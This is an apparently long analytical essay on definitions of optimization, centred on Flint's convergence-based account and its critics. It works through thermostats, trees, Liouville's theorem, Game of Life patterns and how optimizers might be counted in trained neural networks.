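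The calculation treats the guess as the whole state, but Flint insists on using the physical configuration of the computer. With the guess alone, we would be studying an inert part that something outside the system is optimizing. The full basin consists of all the arrangements of the computer's atoms in which it works and is running this program with a suitable guess in memory. The line of possible guesses is a thin slice through that basin. In most other directions, a small change is enough to leave the basin, since changing a few bits of the code can stop the program from working.

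### Balls, builders and trees

A ball in a valley is also an optimizing system, because we can move or push it while it is rolling and it will still come to rest at the bottom. If we change its shape to a cube, it will not.

Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The target is the same, but the system can now handle disturbances that would have stopped the ball on its own. If there is a barrier across the slope, for example, the robot can lift the ball over it. Flint concludes that the ball alone shows a weak degree of optimization and the ball with the robot a stronger one, with a range of systems in between. People who think the ball obviously isn't an optimizer may find this unsatisfying, because the definition puts it at the low end of the scale instead of excluding it.

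Flint imagines builders constructing a house in a sealed chamber with materials, food, beds, a power supply, a blueprint and a reason to do the work. Left alone, the contents of the chamber tend towards a configuration that includes the house in the blueprint. If someone knocks down some walls and moves the bricks at night, the builders will repair the damage the next day. But the system can't recover if its atoms are scrambled so thoroughly that no builders remain.

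The tree is the most important of these examples because no one in it has a plan. Flint considers a sealed cube, 100 metres on each side, with fertile soil at the bottom, suitable air above and one tree. If we rearranged the atoms in the cube at random, we would almost always get a thin gas. Only a tiny fraction of the arrangements contain a living tree or a seed that could become one, and these form the basin. In a much smaller set of arrangements, the tree is as large as its biology, soil and air allow, and the tree grows towards this set. If we move the soil, strip some leaves or cut off a branch, the tree will keep growing, but into a different shape. It may even sprout a new trunk if we cut it down at the base. Flint wrote in 2020 that no machine could recover from comparable damage.

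Natural selection explains how the seed came to exist, but it isn't in the cube, so it isn't the optimizer here. DNA is a better candidate, since it stays the same throughout the tree's life and damage to it can be fatal. But every cell has its own copy, so damage to a few copies hardly matters, and DNA does nothing without the cell that reads it and the tree that collects water and energy. Flint concludes that a tree doesn't divide into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. The definition doesn't require intentions. Flint sets aside whether "real" optimization needs them, but suspects that people expect to find a central mind because they think, not very accurately, that they have one themselves.

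### Billiard balls, satellites and the universe

Some systems don't qualify. If we move one ball on a billiard table while all the balls are bouncing around, they will probably come to rest in quite different places. Flint finds no target set that the table heads for despite the disturbance, and says that it isn't robust in any dimension. This seems too strong, because friction eventually brings the balls to rest however we disturb them, and the states in which nothing is moving are a small part of the table's possible states. Flint is right if the target is a particular arrangement of the balls, but the table converges to stillness as reliably as the ball in the valley converges to its target.

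A satellite in orbit is more predictable than billiard balls, since a small push makes only a small difference at first. But the push puts the satellite on a new orbit and it doesn't return to the old one, so Flint doesn't count it as an optimizing system.

Later in the essay, Flint gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states that a system eventually settles into, and says all these states belong to the target set. This contradicts the earlier verdict. A system pushed slightly off a stable limit cycle returns to it. The square-root program with a step size of 0.1375 does something like this, because a guess close to 1.15 or 1.58 soon falls back into the same alternation. An idealized satellite has a family of neighboring orbits, and none of them attracts the others, so the earlier verdict is right and the satellite is a bad example of a limit cycle.

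Flint decides that the universe as a whole doesn't qualify as an optimizing system, or is at most an extremely weak one, because its target set is almost as large as its basin of attraction. The second law of thermodynamics implies that the universe evolves towards maximum disorder, apparently from any starting point. But almost every possible configuration of its matter is already a nearly uniform gas. The basin adds little except unusual configurations with stars and galaxies in them.

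The same law creates a difficulty for the other examples. If we seal the builders in their chamber for long enough, the power will run out, the house will fall apart, and eventually only gas will remain. Strictly speaking, no closed system stays in its target set forever. Flint isn't very worried about this, since engineers say that a regulator keeps a house warm without adding that both will decay one day. To make the definition more precise, Flint suggests either assuming that the system has an outside source of power or asking only whether, up to some chosen time, it tends towards its target set.

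### Where the bottle cap and the liver end up

For the bottle cap, the system consists of the bottle, the cap and the water, and its configurations are the possible positions of the water molecules. Molecules that start in the bottle stay there, so the basin is the set of configurations with all the water inside. The target set is the same set, so the system doesn't move from a larger set to a smaller one. Flint compares the cap to a rock on a beach, which holds together without tending towards anything. If we put a molecule outside the bottle, nothing brings it back. Flint first presents this as another reason to exclude the cap, but then points out that it is the same reason, since a system that brought the molecule back would have a basin larger than its target set.

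The cap scored 10 bits when we judged it by results, but that score doesn't measure whether the water would return. The superintelligent cap passes the new test because it uses its arms to get back on if someone unscrews it. Configurations with the cap off are therefore in its basin but not in its target set.

Flint answers the liver example less directly. Flint takes the system to be a person trying to make money, together with the rest of the world economy. The target set is the configurations in which the person's bank balance is high. There is no highest possible balance, so the system can always go further in the same direction instead of settling at a fixed point. People can overcome many obstacles to making money, so this is an optimizing system, and it wouldn't be one if the person had no liver. But Flint thinks the question of whether the liver is "the part that is doing the optimization"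 generally has no answer. We don't ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. A car won't move without its fuel pump, but that doesn't make the pump the source of the car's motion. Flint thinks we should drop the question about the liver and ask only about the whole system.

This seems right about many parts of many systems, but Filan had asked only whether the liver optimizes his bank balance. A commenter on his post suggested that an optimizer must sense the state of something, have at least two ways of affecting it, and use what it senses to act in ways that tend to raise some objective. The liver senses the blood, which is a very poor guide to a bank balance. The bottle cap fails the test because it senses nothing and can do only one thing.

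We can get a similar result from Flint's own test by disturbing different things. If extra waste gets into the blood, the liver removes it. If somebody empties the person's bank account, the person may look for more work, but the liver goes on as before. This suggests that the liver and the blood form an optimizing system for clean blood, and that the liver has no comparable connection to money. But Flint asks for systems that are physically closed, and a liver and some blood would not keep working for long without the rest of the body, so to use the test this way we have to treat the rest of the body as something like an outside power source.

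Flint concludes more broadly that we shouldn't expect every question of the form "is X an optimizer?" to have an answer. On this view, Filan's programmer should instead ask what her controller and its surroundings converge on together.

### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint describes optimizing systems along three dimensions, one of which is robustness. Robustness is how many ways we can disturb a system, and by how much, without changing where it is heading. A self-driving car can still reach its destination if we move it to another street, but perhaps not if we change a few critical values in its computer's memory.

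Duality is how clearly we can separate the part that does the optimizing (the engine) from the part it optimizes (the object). Retargetability is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target set while leaving it equally robust.

| | Robustness | Duality | Retargetability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Recovers if we move or push it, but not if a barrier is in the way | No obvious engine | Low: a different target generally needs a different valley |
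| Tree | Recovers from the loss of leaves, branches and even its trunk | None | Intermediate: new leaf shapes need the same genetic change in every cell |
| Robot moving a ball | Gets the ball past barriers, but small faults in the robot can disable it | High: the robot is the engine and the ball is the object | High: a few memory cells hold the goal |

We can't always rank systems by robustness. Adding a robot to the valley helps the system cope with more disturbances to the ball, but it also creates many more ways for a tiny change to break the system. Flipping one bit in the robot's memory might leave it motionless, whereas hardly any change that small would stop a ball from rolling downhill. A tree survives damage to itself better than a robot does, but it can't do much about obstacles elsewhere.

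Some tiny changes to the robot redirect it instead of breaking it. If we reverse the sign of the right calculation, it may move the ball to the highest point just as persistently. Flint thinks such changes may point towards something like the concept of an agent. They also matter to anyone who wants to use such systems, because finding the right small changes lets them choose what the system converges on.

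The square-root program shows why the new system must be equally robust. Changing the 2 in the code to a 3 retargets the program successfully: it converges on the square roots of three, and the edge of its basin moves only from 22.41 to 22.43. If we reverse the sign of the step size, the program climbs the function instead of descending it. It converges on 0, the top of the hump between the two roots, but only from guesses between −√2 and √2. From anywhere further out, it climbs without end. The program has a new target, but its basin is about sixteen times narrower than the old one.

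Retargetability also helps distinguish the thermostat from the walls, even though their equations have the same form. Both the heated room and the unheated one return to a resting temperature after a disturbance, so both are optimizing systems by Flint's definition. But if we turn the thermostat's dial from 20 to 25 degrees, the heated room settles at 22.5 degrees instead of 18, and recovers from an open window just as quickly as before. To change where the unheated room settles, we would have to change the weather. The dial isn't microscopic, but turning it is a small change to a small part of the system, and the walls have no part like it. This gives us a reason to treat the heater differently without asking, as Bedau did, whether anyone benefits from it.

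Eric Drexler has argued that many useful AI systems are not goal-directed agents. Flint draws on this work to describe optimizing systems as a class larger than goal-directed agents but smaller than all AI services. A robot with the goal of moving a ball somewhere is an agent. A tree is an optimizing system but not an agent, though it is not an AI system either. A network that identifies faces in a single pass through its layers is an AI system but, according to Flint, not an optimizing system.

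A strong chess program playing a weaker opponent seems to belong with the robot. From a wide range of positions, the game tends towards one in which the program has won. If someone interferes by moving a piece, the program plays on from the new position and still wins unless the damage is too great. Hubinger and colleagues count the program as an optimizer because it searches, but here search is only one possible explanation of why it converges. A program that looked up perfect moves in a table would recover from the interference at least as well, although it would be much harder to retarget.

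## Objections to the convergence definition and attempts to repair it

Flint admitted that an optimizing system is very close to a dynamical system with an attractor. A reviewer of *The ground of optimization* replied that it is exactly such a system, so the definition is valuable only if people can do something new with it. Flint had also wondered whether the theory covers systems that converge in some respects but not in others. The reviewer said that it does, because an attractor can be a surface of states rather than a single point.

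The reviewer also called the clause about disturbances redundant. If a system reaches its target from every state in the basin, it will still reach it after being pushed from one of those states to another, because the new state is also a possible starting point.

This is right about a single push, but not about repeated ones. Near the root, the square-root program takes 43 steps to halve an error. If someone adds 0.01 to the guess every 43 steps, the error eventually swings between 0.02 just after a push and 0.01 just before the next. The program then gets no closer and never stops, even though every push leaves the guess well inside the basin. The clause about disturbances does add something if it means that a system must recover faster than disturbances arrive, but Flint doesn't say how often they may come.

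The clause also matters if a disturbance changes something that the analyst left out of the state. If the state of the ball in the valley is just its position and velocity, a new barrier across the slope changes the rule by which the ball moves, rather than pushing the ball to another state, so we can't use the old basin to predict what will happen.

### Learning

The reviewer's main complaint was that the definition leaves out learning. In the reviewer's view, an agent can steer any world in a certain class towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without this condition, a study of the risks of optimization has to include pandemics, runaway global warming and vacuum decay (a hypothetical event in which a bubble of lower-energy space forms and expands). These all converge on something, but call for very different precautions. Another commenter asked whether a black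 hole makes its galaxy a system that optimizes for a bigger black hole. Flint said yes, compared it to the ball in the valley, and agreed that the definition is not yet a good account of agency.

The thermostat from the earlier calculation shows what learning would add. Suppose an electrician reverses its wires, so that it cools the room when it should heat it. The room's temperature then changes at the rate

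dT/dt = −0.1(T − 0) − 0.9(20 − T) = 0.8T − 18

At 18 degrees, the room loses 3.6 degrees an hour, and the thermostat cools it harder as it gets colder. A thermostat that learns could test the switch, measure whether the temperature rises or falls, and adjust how it uses the switch.

We can describe this difference in Flint's terms if we count the wiring as part of the state. The learning thermostat reaches 20 degrees whichever way round the wires are, so its basin is larger. Shah suggested something similar in the discussion of Flint's essay. He says that an object solves a task if adding it to the task's surroundings turns them into an optimizing system for the task's target, and is more general if it solves more tasks, and more varied ones. This seems a good reply, although it only lets us rank objects by degree, and the reviewer wanted a boundary.

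Requiring learning may not put the boundary in the right place. A population of bacteria can adapt to a drug that none of its ancestors encountered, which looks rather like coping with an unknown world. Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025) define agency, without mentioning learning, as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and they still call it notoriously difficult to determine which systems have it.

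The reviewer also asked for an AI system that is an optimizing system but not an agent, since Flint's only example was a tree. The chess program that looks up its moves in a table may be one, since it never learns and would be useless if the rules changed.

### Optima without time

Flint's definition describes a system that changes state over time. A commenter objected that optimization problems don't require time. The problem "find the x that makes f(x) smallest" has no before or after, and a program can solve it by algebra, as the third theatre program did, without producing a series of guesses that someone could disturb.

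If someone overwrites the result of that program's algebra with 60 just before it prints, the program will print 60. The program by itself doesn't recover. But suppose the theatre runs it every morning and posts the answer on a sign. If a prankster changes the sign from $50 to $70 in the afternoon, it will show $50 again the next day. Flint would want us to look at the theatre as a whole, which converges on the best price.

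But a program containing only the number 50 would correct the sign just as well. If demand changes so that the theatre can sell 120 − p tickets, and somebody enters the new formula, the solver posts $60 while the other program still posts $50. So the solver's advantage is that it can be retargeted, which we would miss if we only checked whether the price returns to $50.

There is also nothing to return to if someone uses a solver just once, for instance to design a bridge. The design may be extraordinarily good, but no later disturbance tests it. Yudkowsky's measure in bits would count this as optimization, but it is hard to see how Flint's definition could without treating the designer and builders as part of the system.

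The commenter also worried about programs that converge on the answer to a smaller problem. To solve x² − 2x − 1 = 0, a program can rewrite it as (x − 1)² = 2 and call the square-root routine. The routine converges on √2, but the answers to the original problem are 1 + √2 and 1 − √2. An AI system might be built the same way, with optimizing routines inside a larger process that doesn't itself iterate. Ensuring that each routine is aimed at the right target would then not be enough to ensure that the whole system is.

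### How small is a small target?

A target set has to be smaller than the basin, and Flint suggested in the discussion that we could measure the degree of optimization by comparing their sizes. In bits, this would be

log₂(size of basin / size of target set)

A program that keeps resetting an 8-bit variable to zero maps 256 possible values to one and scores 8 bits. If the variable has 64 bits, the program scores 64, although the task is no harder. One commenter pointed out that we can inflate any system's score this way by adding dummy variables to its description and supposing that they all go to zero after one step. The basin then grows as much as we like while the target set stays the same size.

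What we choose to count can also change the result. Suppose we shake a box of 100 coins. However they start, there will almost always be between 40 and 60 heads afterwards. About 96% of all possible arrangements have that many, so if we count arrangements, the target set is nearly as large as the basin and shaking scores about 0.05 bits. If we count only the number of heads, 21 of the 101 possibilities are in the target set, so shaking scores 2.3 bits. Commenters disagreed in the same way about death and disorder. Some said there are far too many ways of being dead for death to be a target, while others thought we care about large-scale descriptions, in which a uniform gas is a single state.

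A natural remedy is to require the simplest adequate description of the system, which would rule out dummy variables. But two people may disagree about which description is simplest. The commenter who raised the problem hoped for a guarantee that their scores would differ by at most a fixed amount, but doubted that such a guarantee exists.

### Different descriptions, different verdicts

Flint excluded the bottle cap because water outside the bottle doesn't go back in. But an open bottle will eventually dry out, however much water it held. Its basin then includes every water level, its target set contains only the empty state, and it dries out again if we pour more water in. A capped bottle also dries out, but much more slowly, because real caps and bottles let a little vapour through. So if we include evaporation in the description, a bottle seems to count as an optimizing system whose target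 is being empty.

A researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory made a similar point about Flint's satellite. A satellite doesn't return to its original orbit after a push, but the thin air at that height slows it down, so it does converge on being scorched debris on the ground. Many satellites carry thrusters to prevent this. If we count the thrusters as part of the system, it converges on the orbit and the drag is a disturbance. If we treat the debris as the target instead, the drag is part of the system and the thrusters are the disturbance.

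The best reply is probably that "is it an optimizing system?" is an incomplete question, like "is it moving?" Whether a system converges is a matter of fact once we specify what belongs to it, which states we distinguish, which disturbances we allow and how long we wait. The satellite converges on different things under different conditions, and we can state those conditions, so it isn't a counterexample.

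Flint's definition doesn't let us call just any outcome a target. *Defining optimization* considers the argument that a system was "optimizing" for exactly what it did. It doesn't regard this as a serious challenge, although a good definition should make clear why. Flint's does so fairly easily. If we start a handful of billiard balls differently, they stop in different places, so the arrangement they reached the first time wasn't a target. The empty bottle is harder to dismiss, because it ends up empty from many starting points. We can only call it a weak and uninteresting case, as Flint said of the ball in a valley.

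### Goals without a finishing line

Another commenter described someone who wants to travel as fast as possible. She has no target set, because at any speed she will try to go faster. If we chose one, such as all speeds above 200 km/h, a driver who gets from 100 to 190 would count as having achieved nothing. The bank balance in Flint's discussion of the liver raises the same problem.

The obvious repair is to replace the target set with a utility function and ask whether the system keeps increasing it. Flint hesitated, because for any system we could find a function that it increases. The commenter offered a counterexample, a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. Nothing happens to the rock, even if we move it out of the box. Only a constant utility function fits, and we can exclude those, just as we exclude target sets that contain everything. Flint came to think the repair was possible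 if we also had a measure that scored constant functions at zero and nearly flat ones very low.

Alex Altair and Dovetail replace the utility function with an ordering, which is weaker because it ranks states without assigning them numbers. In their approach, a system optimizes when its state moves up the ordering. *Order-theoretic optimization* describes an order relation as any abstract way to put things in order, such as by height or weight. It works at this level of generality because a theorem that needs fewer assumptions is more likely to apply to the real world.

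The driver fits easily, because each higher speed ranks above the last. Flint's target sets fit too, because they are orderings with two ranks, one for states in the target set and one for the rest. If a disturbance pushes the system down the ordering and the system then climbs again, it has recovered, even if it never reaches the top.

However, we can rank any states by when they occurred, and a system that never repeats a state then climbs the ranking whatever it does. To avoid this, we have to require that the system climb the same ordering from many starting points. Many simple systems still meet this condition because they have a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every trajectory until the system comes to rest. For the unheated room, it is the difference between the temperatures inside and outside. So the ordering approach accounts better for the driver, but it doesn't exclude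 the walls.

Dovetail counts attractors as optimizers anyway, but concedes that simple ones are not "paragons of optimization", since optimization interests people because it is unusual or impressive. One forum commenter suggests that agents differ from other optimizers in what they need to choose between gambles. Suppose an agent ranks five states from A (worst) to E (best), and can have either a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, or a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ranking alone doesn't determine which gamble is better. If the states are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both gambles are worth 2.4 on average. If E is worth 5 instead, the second gamble is better, and if E is worth 3.5, it is worse. A ball rolling downhill never faces such a choice, so an ordering of states is enough to describe it, but an agent that acts under uncertainty needs numerical values for the states.

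### Why a closed system can't converge

Flint requires an optimizing system to be physically closed, and this conflicts with a basic theorem of classical mechanics. The full state of a closed system consists of the position and momentum of every particle, and physicists call the space of all states phase space. If every state in a region of phase space evolves for an hour, the region may stretch into thin threads, but by Liouville's theorem its volume stays the same.

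For a single particle with position q, momentum p and energy H, the equations of motion are

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

To find how fast a small patch of phase space grows, we differentiate the first rate with respect to q, the second with respect to p, and add:

∂²H/∂q∂p − ∂²H/∂p∂q = 0

So the patch's volume stays the same. Suppose that a basin has a volume of 8 and that every state in it ends up in a target set with a volume of 1. The states from the basin would still take up a volume of 8, so they wouldn't fit. A closed classical system therefore can't meet the requirement in Flint's definition that the target set be smaller than the basin.

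The graph of the ball in the valley seems to contradict this only because it leaves out the atoms of the ball and the valley. The ball's point spirals inwards from anywhere in the basin, but friction heats the atoms, and the range of states they might be in grows by as much as the region on the graph shrinks.

In a toy version, the ball can be at four heights, from 0 to 3, and each time it drops by one, the heat it gives off multiplies the number of ways to arrange the valley's atoms by ten. There is 1 arrangement with the ball at height 3, 10 at height 2, 100 at height 1 and 1000 at the bottom, which makes 1111 states in all. The laws of motion shuffle these states and never send two of them to the same one, so at any later time exactly 1000 of the 1111 starting states have led to the bottom and 111 have led somewhere higher. If the shuffling is thorough, a ball that starts at the top will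 be at the bottom about 90% of the time. When a real one-kilogram ball rolls down by a metre at room temperature, the number of arrangements grows by a factor of about 10 to the power of 10²¹, so nobody will ever see an exception.

We can repair the definition by grouping states together, which physicists call coarse-graining. If we distinguish only the four heights of the ball, the system goes from four possibilities to one and scores 2 bits. If we count all 1111 states, it scores 0.15 bits. The system does converge in the coarse description, though this is overwhelmingly probable rather than certain. *draft introduction to optimization* similarly describes optimization as something "statistical in nature" that we can't see from the laws of physics alone.

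But coarse-graining undermines Flint's reason for excluding the universe. The universe's target set was almost as large as its basin because Flint counted every arrangement of matter. If we count the tree's arrangements in the same way, its target set can't be smaller than its basin either. A commenter made this point with a mushroom growing in a sealed box, where there are far more ways to arrange the atoms after it has grown than before. If we instead group arrangements by what they look like, the tree and the mushroom qualify as optimizing systems, but so does a universe that fades from stars and galaxies into uniform gas. Anyone who wants to include the tree but exclude the universe needs another reason for treating them differently.

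The other solution is to let energy in and heat out. Liouville's theorem applies to a room together with everything it exchanges heat with, but not to the room alone. In the thermostat's equation, a 10-degree range of starting temperatures shrinks to 3.7 degrees in an hour, and the disorder goes outside with the heat. Living things depend on the same exchange. The Johns Hopkins researcher imagined a one-way cap that lets water molecules into the bottle but not out, which would gather all the water in a sealed room and so pass Flint's test. Such a cap would break the second law of thermodynamics unless it had a power supply and got rid of heat.

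Flint's two remedies for eventual decay were an outside power source and a time limit. *Defining optimization* similarly concludes that optimization may be temporary in ergodic systems, whose trajectories eventually spread over the whole state space. A time limit doesn't help with Liouville's theorem, because volume stays the same at every moment. We therefore need the outside source, but that makes the system open. Flint insisted on closed systems so that nobody would study an inert part and overlook whatever was acting on it. With an open system, we could call the guess in the computer's memory the system and treat the rest of the computer as its surroundings.

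We could perhaps keep most of what Flint wanted by allowing the surroundings to supply energy and absorb heat, but not to respond to how far the system is from its target. The power station could then stay outside the system, but the processor that corrects the guess would have to be inside it.

### Definitions in the Game of Life

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar tried to make Flint's terms exact in a much simpler world, a grid invented by the mathematician John Conway in which every cell is alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are, and every other cell dies or stays dead. Unlike classical mechanics, this rule loses information. For example, a board with a single live cell and an empty board both become empty. Liouville's theorem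 therefore has no counterpart here, and many states can turn into one.

Krakovna and Kumar match Flint's examples with patterns on the grid. A block, a square of four live cells, stays as it is, like the bottle cap. A glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally and, like the satellite, doesn't return to its old path if something deflects it. An eater can absorb a glider and return to its original shape, which makes it their counterpart to the ball in the valley. They also imagine a mobile eater that looks for other patterns to consume, like the valley with a robot.

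The grid has no boundary between an agent and its environment, so they define an operation that puts the two together. Take a pattern p and a board c, called the context. Cut a hole in c that covers the live cells of p and a border one cell wide, and put p in the hole. The result is a board, c(p). A property P is a set of boards. Then

p is robust for P within a set of contexts C if, for every c in C, the board c(p) eventually reaches P

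The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts for which this holds. The contexts also include the disturbances, since a context may contain a glider that hits the pattern a hundred steps later. Krakovna and Kumar note that some outside interference probably can't be represented this way.

Suppose the set of contexts C consists of all boards containing the block and one other live cell, separated from the block by at least two dead cells. The lone cell has no live neighbours, so it dies. No dead cell has three live neighbours, so none comes to life. Each cell of the block has three live neighbours, so the block survives. After one step, the board contains only the block. The lone cell could have been in infinitely many places, so infinitely many contexts lead to the same board. By the definition, the block, which is the counterpart of the bottle cap, is therefore robust for a tiny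 target within an infinite set of contexts.

Krakovna and Kumar noticed this problem themselves. They first counted the empty board as an optimizing system, then added a correction that any finite pattern would qualify in the same way, which is "not very interesting". The block does worse if C contains boards with other stationary patterns that don't interfere with it. Each context then leads to a different final board, so the smallest property for which the block is robust has as many members as C. Flint excludes the bottle cap for the same reason. The eater has an advantage only if C contains something that could have damaged it, such as a glider on the right path.

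Intuitively, the eater copes with a larger set of contexts than the block, but Krakovna and Kumar leave "larger" undefined. They mention counting the boards in a set, counting live cells, and measuring the length of the shortest program that describes the set. Counting boards doesn't work, because the set of boards with one live cell and the set of all boards with finitely many live cells are both countably infinite.

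One commenter proposed treating parts of the grid as separate optimizing systems if they reach their targets before they can affect each other. A lone cell far from an eater dies on its own, so we don't attribute its death to the eater. This proposal also handles the block, but it brings back the baseline from the definitions based on results, because we have to ask what the lone cell would have done without the block. A backup that would have done the same job then creates the same problem as it did with the two thermostats.

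Similarly, a pattern is retargetable for a set of goals if, for each goal, a small change to the pattern makes it robust for that goal within the same contexts. A glider gun, which fires gliders at regular intervals, can send them into any of the four quarters of the board if we rotate it. The rotation is a small change to describe, although it moves many cells. A pattern that works as a general-purpose computer can compute something else if we change its input.

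Krakovna and Kumar suspect that robustness and retargetability may conflict, because whatever lets us redirect a system easily also lets the environment redirect it. We can set a thermostat to the temperature we want by turning its dial, but a child can turn the dial too. *Robust Constraint*, an unfinished note, may point to a way of combining the two properties. It speculates that discussions of AI risk are really about a two-level arrangement, in which one set of constraints acts on another. On this reading, the thermostat holds the temperature steady, and an owner who checks the dial every evening holds the thermostat's setting steady. The owner can still choose a new temperature, but will undo a child's change at the next evening's check.

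They also ask for theorems about what a pattern must contain to be robust, for example whether some contexts require it to do something like perception. Control theory already has a result of this kind, the internal model principle. The principle is roughly that a controller can completely cancel a whole class of disturbances only if it contains a model of the process that produces them. A May 2025 post that cites *The ground of optimization* proposes seven ways to improve this result.

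The gradient-descent thermostat, which brings the room to exactly 20 degrees in any constant weather, illustrates the principle. Once the error is zero, its heater output stays constant, and a constant is a very simple model of weather that doesn't change. Now suppose the outside temperature falls steadily by one degree an hour. The heater's output has to rise by 0.1 every hour, but it rises only while there is an error. The thermostat's rule raises the output each hour by 10 times the gain times the error, so with a gain of 0.01, an error of one degree produces the 0.1 it needs. The room therefore settles at 19 degrees and stays there for as long as the outside temperature keeps falling. To remove that last degree of error, the thermostat needs another component that tracks how fast the weather is changing. In this narrow setting, we can infer something about a system's insides from what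 it recovers from, as long as we know which disturbances it faced and it cancelled them exactly.

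## How each definition counts optimizers in a trained network

To count the optimizers in a trained network, we first have to decide what the system includes. Suppose a programmer asks a language model to fix a program. We could define the system as the model's weights while gradient descent is adjusting them, the calculation that produces a single token, the model as it writes a long answer and reads back its own words, or the model together with a computer on which it runs code. The same test can give different results for different choices of system.

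### Four places to draw the boundary

During training, the weights are the state that changes, and gradient descent changes them. Gradient descent is the base optimizer, so the count is at least one whatever model it produces.

The smallest unit worth examining in a trained network is a forward pass, in which an input goes through the layers once. The network's output can't affect its input during that pass, so there is no feedback through the outside world. The pass could still contain a search, with some layers generating options and later layers comparing them. For example, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, in *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, hypothesize that transformers, the networks behind most language models, have a bias towards running a learned optimization process within the forward pass.

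A language model writes one token per pass and reads the extended text on the next pass, so a computation can continue over many passes. Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimizers to be more likely in systems that can save and recall intermediate results, because a complicated algorithm then has more time to finish. Their example was a recurrent network, which passes activations from one step to the next. OpenAI's GPT-3 has no such separate memory and works from the text so far. In a 2020 forum discussion, one commenter argued that the lack of a separate memory makes no real difference, since a recurrent network computes its memory from the same history.

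Another commenter tried to show a difference with a game. A player chooses a secret number, announces a scrambled version that nobody can feasibly unscramble, and later has to reveal the number. A recurrent network can keep the number in its memory, but a network that sees only the transcript would have to undo the scrambling. The commenter then found that this second network can recompute the number if the transcript includes the random bits it used to choose it. So the two kinds of network are equivalent here only if we count the source of randomness as part of what the model reads.

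The widest boundary includes the model's tools. Suppose the model writes ten possible repairs, runs the programmer's tests on each and keeps the one that passes the most. The model and the computer together meet the 2019 definition, with the repairs as options and the tests as an explicit objective. But the tests are in a file, and the weights may contain only a tendency to write several repairs and try them out. Whether this case meets the 2019 definition therefore depends on whether we count the computer as part of the system. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, where Wentworth set out his example with the pile of rocks, would class this as search in the territory. If the model instead predicted which repair would work and wrote only that one, the search would be in its map.

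Even if we settle the boundary, a single network may run more than one search. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a mesa-optimizer is the network itself, carrying out an optimization process, and not a "subagent" that emerges inside it. By their definition, each network counts as one optimizer or none. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of one part of their paper, saw a difference between being an optimizer and containing one. A network might use the same search machinery to predict what other agents will do and to plan its own actions. Similarly, when a chess program looks for its opponent's best reply, it briefly searches for moves that are bad for itself, but it would be strange to count that search as a second optimizer aimed at making the program lose.

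### Four networks under the four tests

The table below uses four networks. The image classifier has 1,000 labels. The reactive game policy plays Pong by turning each screen directly into a paddle movement, with no memory. The recurrent planner solves a puzzle by comparing several sequences of moves in its activations and carrying out the best one. We assume it works this way, since nobody could be sure from its play. The language model repairs programs and can run them.

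| | Results | Search | Feedback | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Yes: the right label has a 1 in 1,000 chance at random, so it scores about 10 bits | Probably not: it scores labels without working out what each would lead to | No: its label doesn't affect the next picture | No: if someone changes the label, nothing changes it back |
| Reactive game policy | Yes: it returns many more balls than random movements would | Probably not: it goes from screen to movement in one pass | Yes: each new screen shows how far the paddle still has to go | Yes, together with the game: if someone moves the paddle, it gets back in line with the ball |
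| Recurrent planner | Yes: random moves would solve far fewer puzzles | Yes: it compares plans by a criterion it contains | Only if it looks at the puzzle again between moves | Together with the puzzle, if it makes a new plan after a disturbance |
| Language model with tools | Yes: random text would almost never pass the tests | Depends on the boundary: the model and computer compare repairs, but the network alone may not | Yes: error messages affect its next attempt | Together with the computer, if it keeps checking: it repairs a fault that someone puts back |

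The test by results counts four optimizers and gives the classifier the same 10 bits as the bottle cap. The test by search counts one, or two if we include the computer. The feedback test counts two or three, depending on how the planner carries out its plans. The convergence test counts up to three optimizing systems, none of which is a network alone.

Some of these verdicts would change if we used the same weights differently. A language model that only continues text has no single target. If we change the opening words, it may write something unrelated, whereas a Go program plays toward a win from almost any position. The classifier could become part of an optimizing system if a factory connected it to a parcel-sorting machine and sent every missorted parcel through again.

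### Why convergence gives no number

Flint's definition applies to whole systems, so the obvious way to count optimizers would be to list the optimizing systems that a network belongs to. When a network plays Pong, the paddle keeps returning to the line of the ball, the ball keeps going back to the other side, and the match tends towards a win. These are three target sets for one network in one game. We could add more by describing the game in finer detail. If a thousand people run the same weights, there are a thousand separate games.

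We also can't count optimizers by looking only at the activations. A recurrent network's activations may settle into an attractor, but that attractor could just store a memory, as a thermostat's dial holds its setting. We would know that part of the network returns to a state, but not whether the network steers anything else.

Shah relates objects to tasks instead of counting optimizers. He proposes that an object solves a task if adding it to the environment makes an optimizing system for the task's target. He means interesting tasks, such as building a chair, rather than getting the air molecules into one particular arrangement. The object's performance depends on how quickly the system reaches the target and how well it withstands disturbances. A program is an "optimizing AI" if it solves at least one interesting task.

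Shah noticed that this includes too much. Accounting software and a human accountant form an optimizing system for correct accounts, since the accountant will find and fix a wrong entry. A video game and its player also qualify, because together they tend towards the player winning. He suggested that such cases might be excluded by requiring the system to withstand disturbances to any human behaviour in the environment. The accounting system would fail this requirement, because errors stay in the accounts if the accountant goes home. But a language model that repairs programs only when somebody asks would also fail a strict version of it, although the model may do nearly all the repair work.

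Shah's definition overstates the role of hardware as well as software. Suppose a room has a thermostat that is complete except for the battery it needs to run. Adding the battery turns the room into an optimizing system for the set temperature, so by this definition the battery solves the task. If only the thermometer were missing, the thermometer would solve it. The relation therefore describes what a part contributes to a particular environment, and whichever part we add last counts as solving the task. This is still useful to Filan's programmer, who knows what she is about to add and roughly where.

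Flint liked Shah's proposal but pointed out that the object needs to be told its goal. A robot that can put a vase in many places has a different number in its memory for each place, so strictly speaking we are adding a different object each time. He suggested using a function that takes a goal and returns the object to add. Shah had imagined that the task would come with instructions. He also saw that an object might be able to do a task and still not do it. For example, he could lock puppies in cages but wouldn't, so his behaviour would never reveal the ability.

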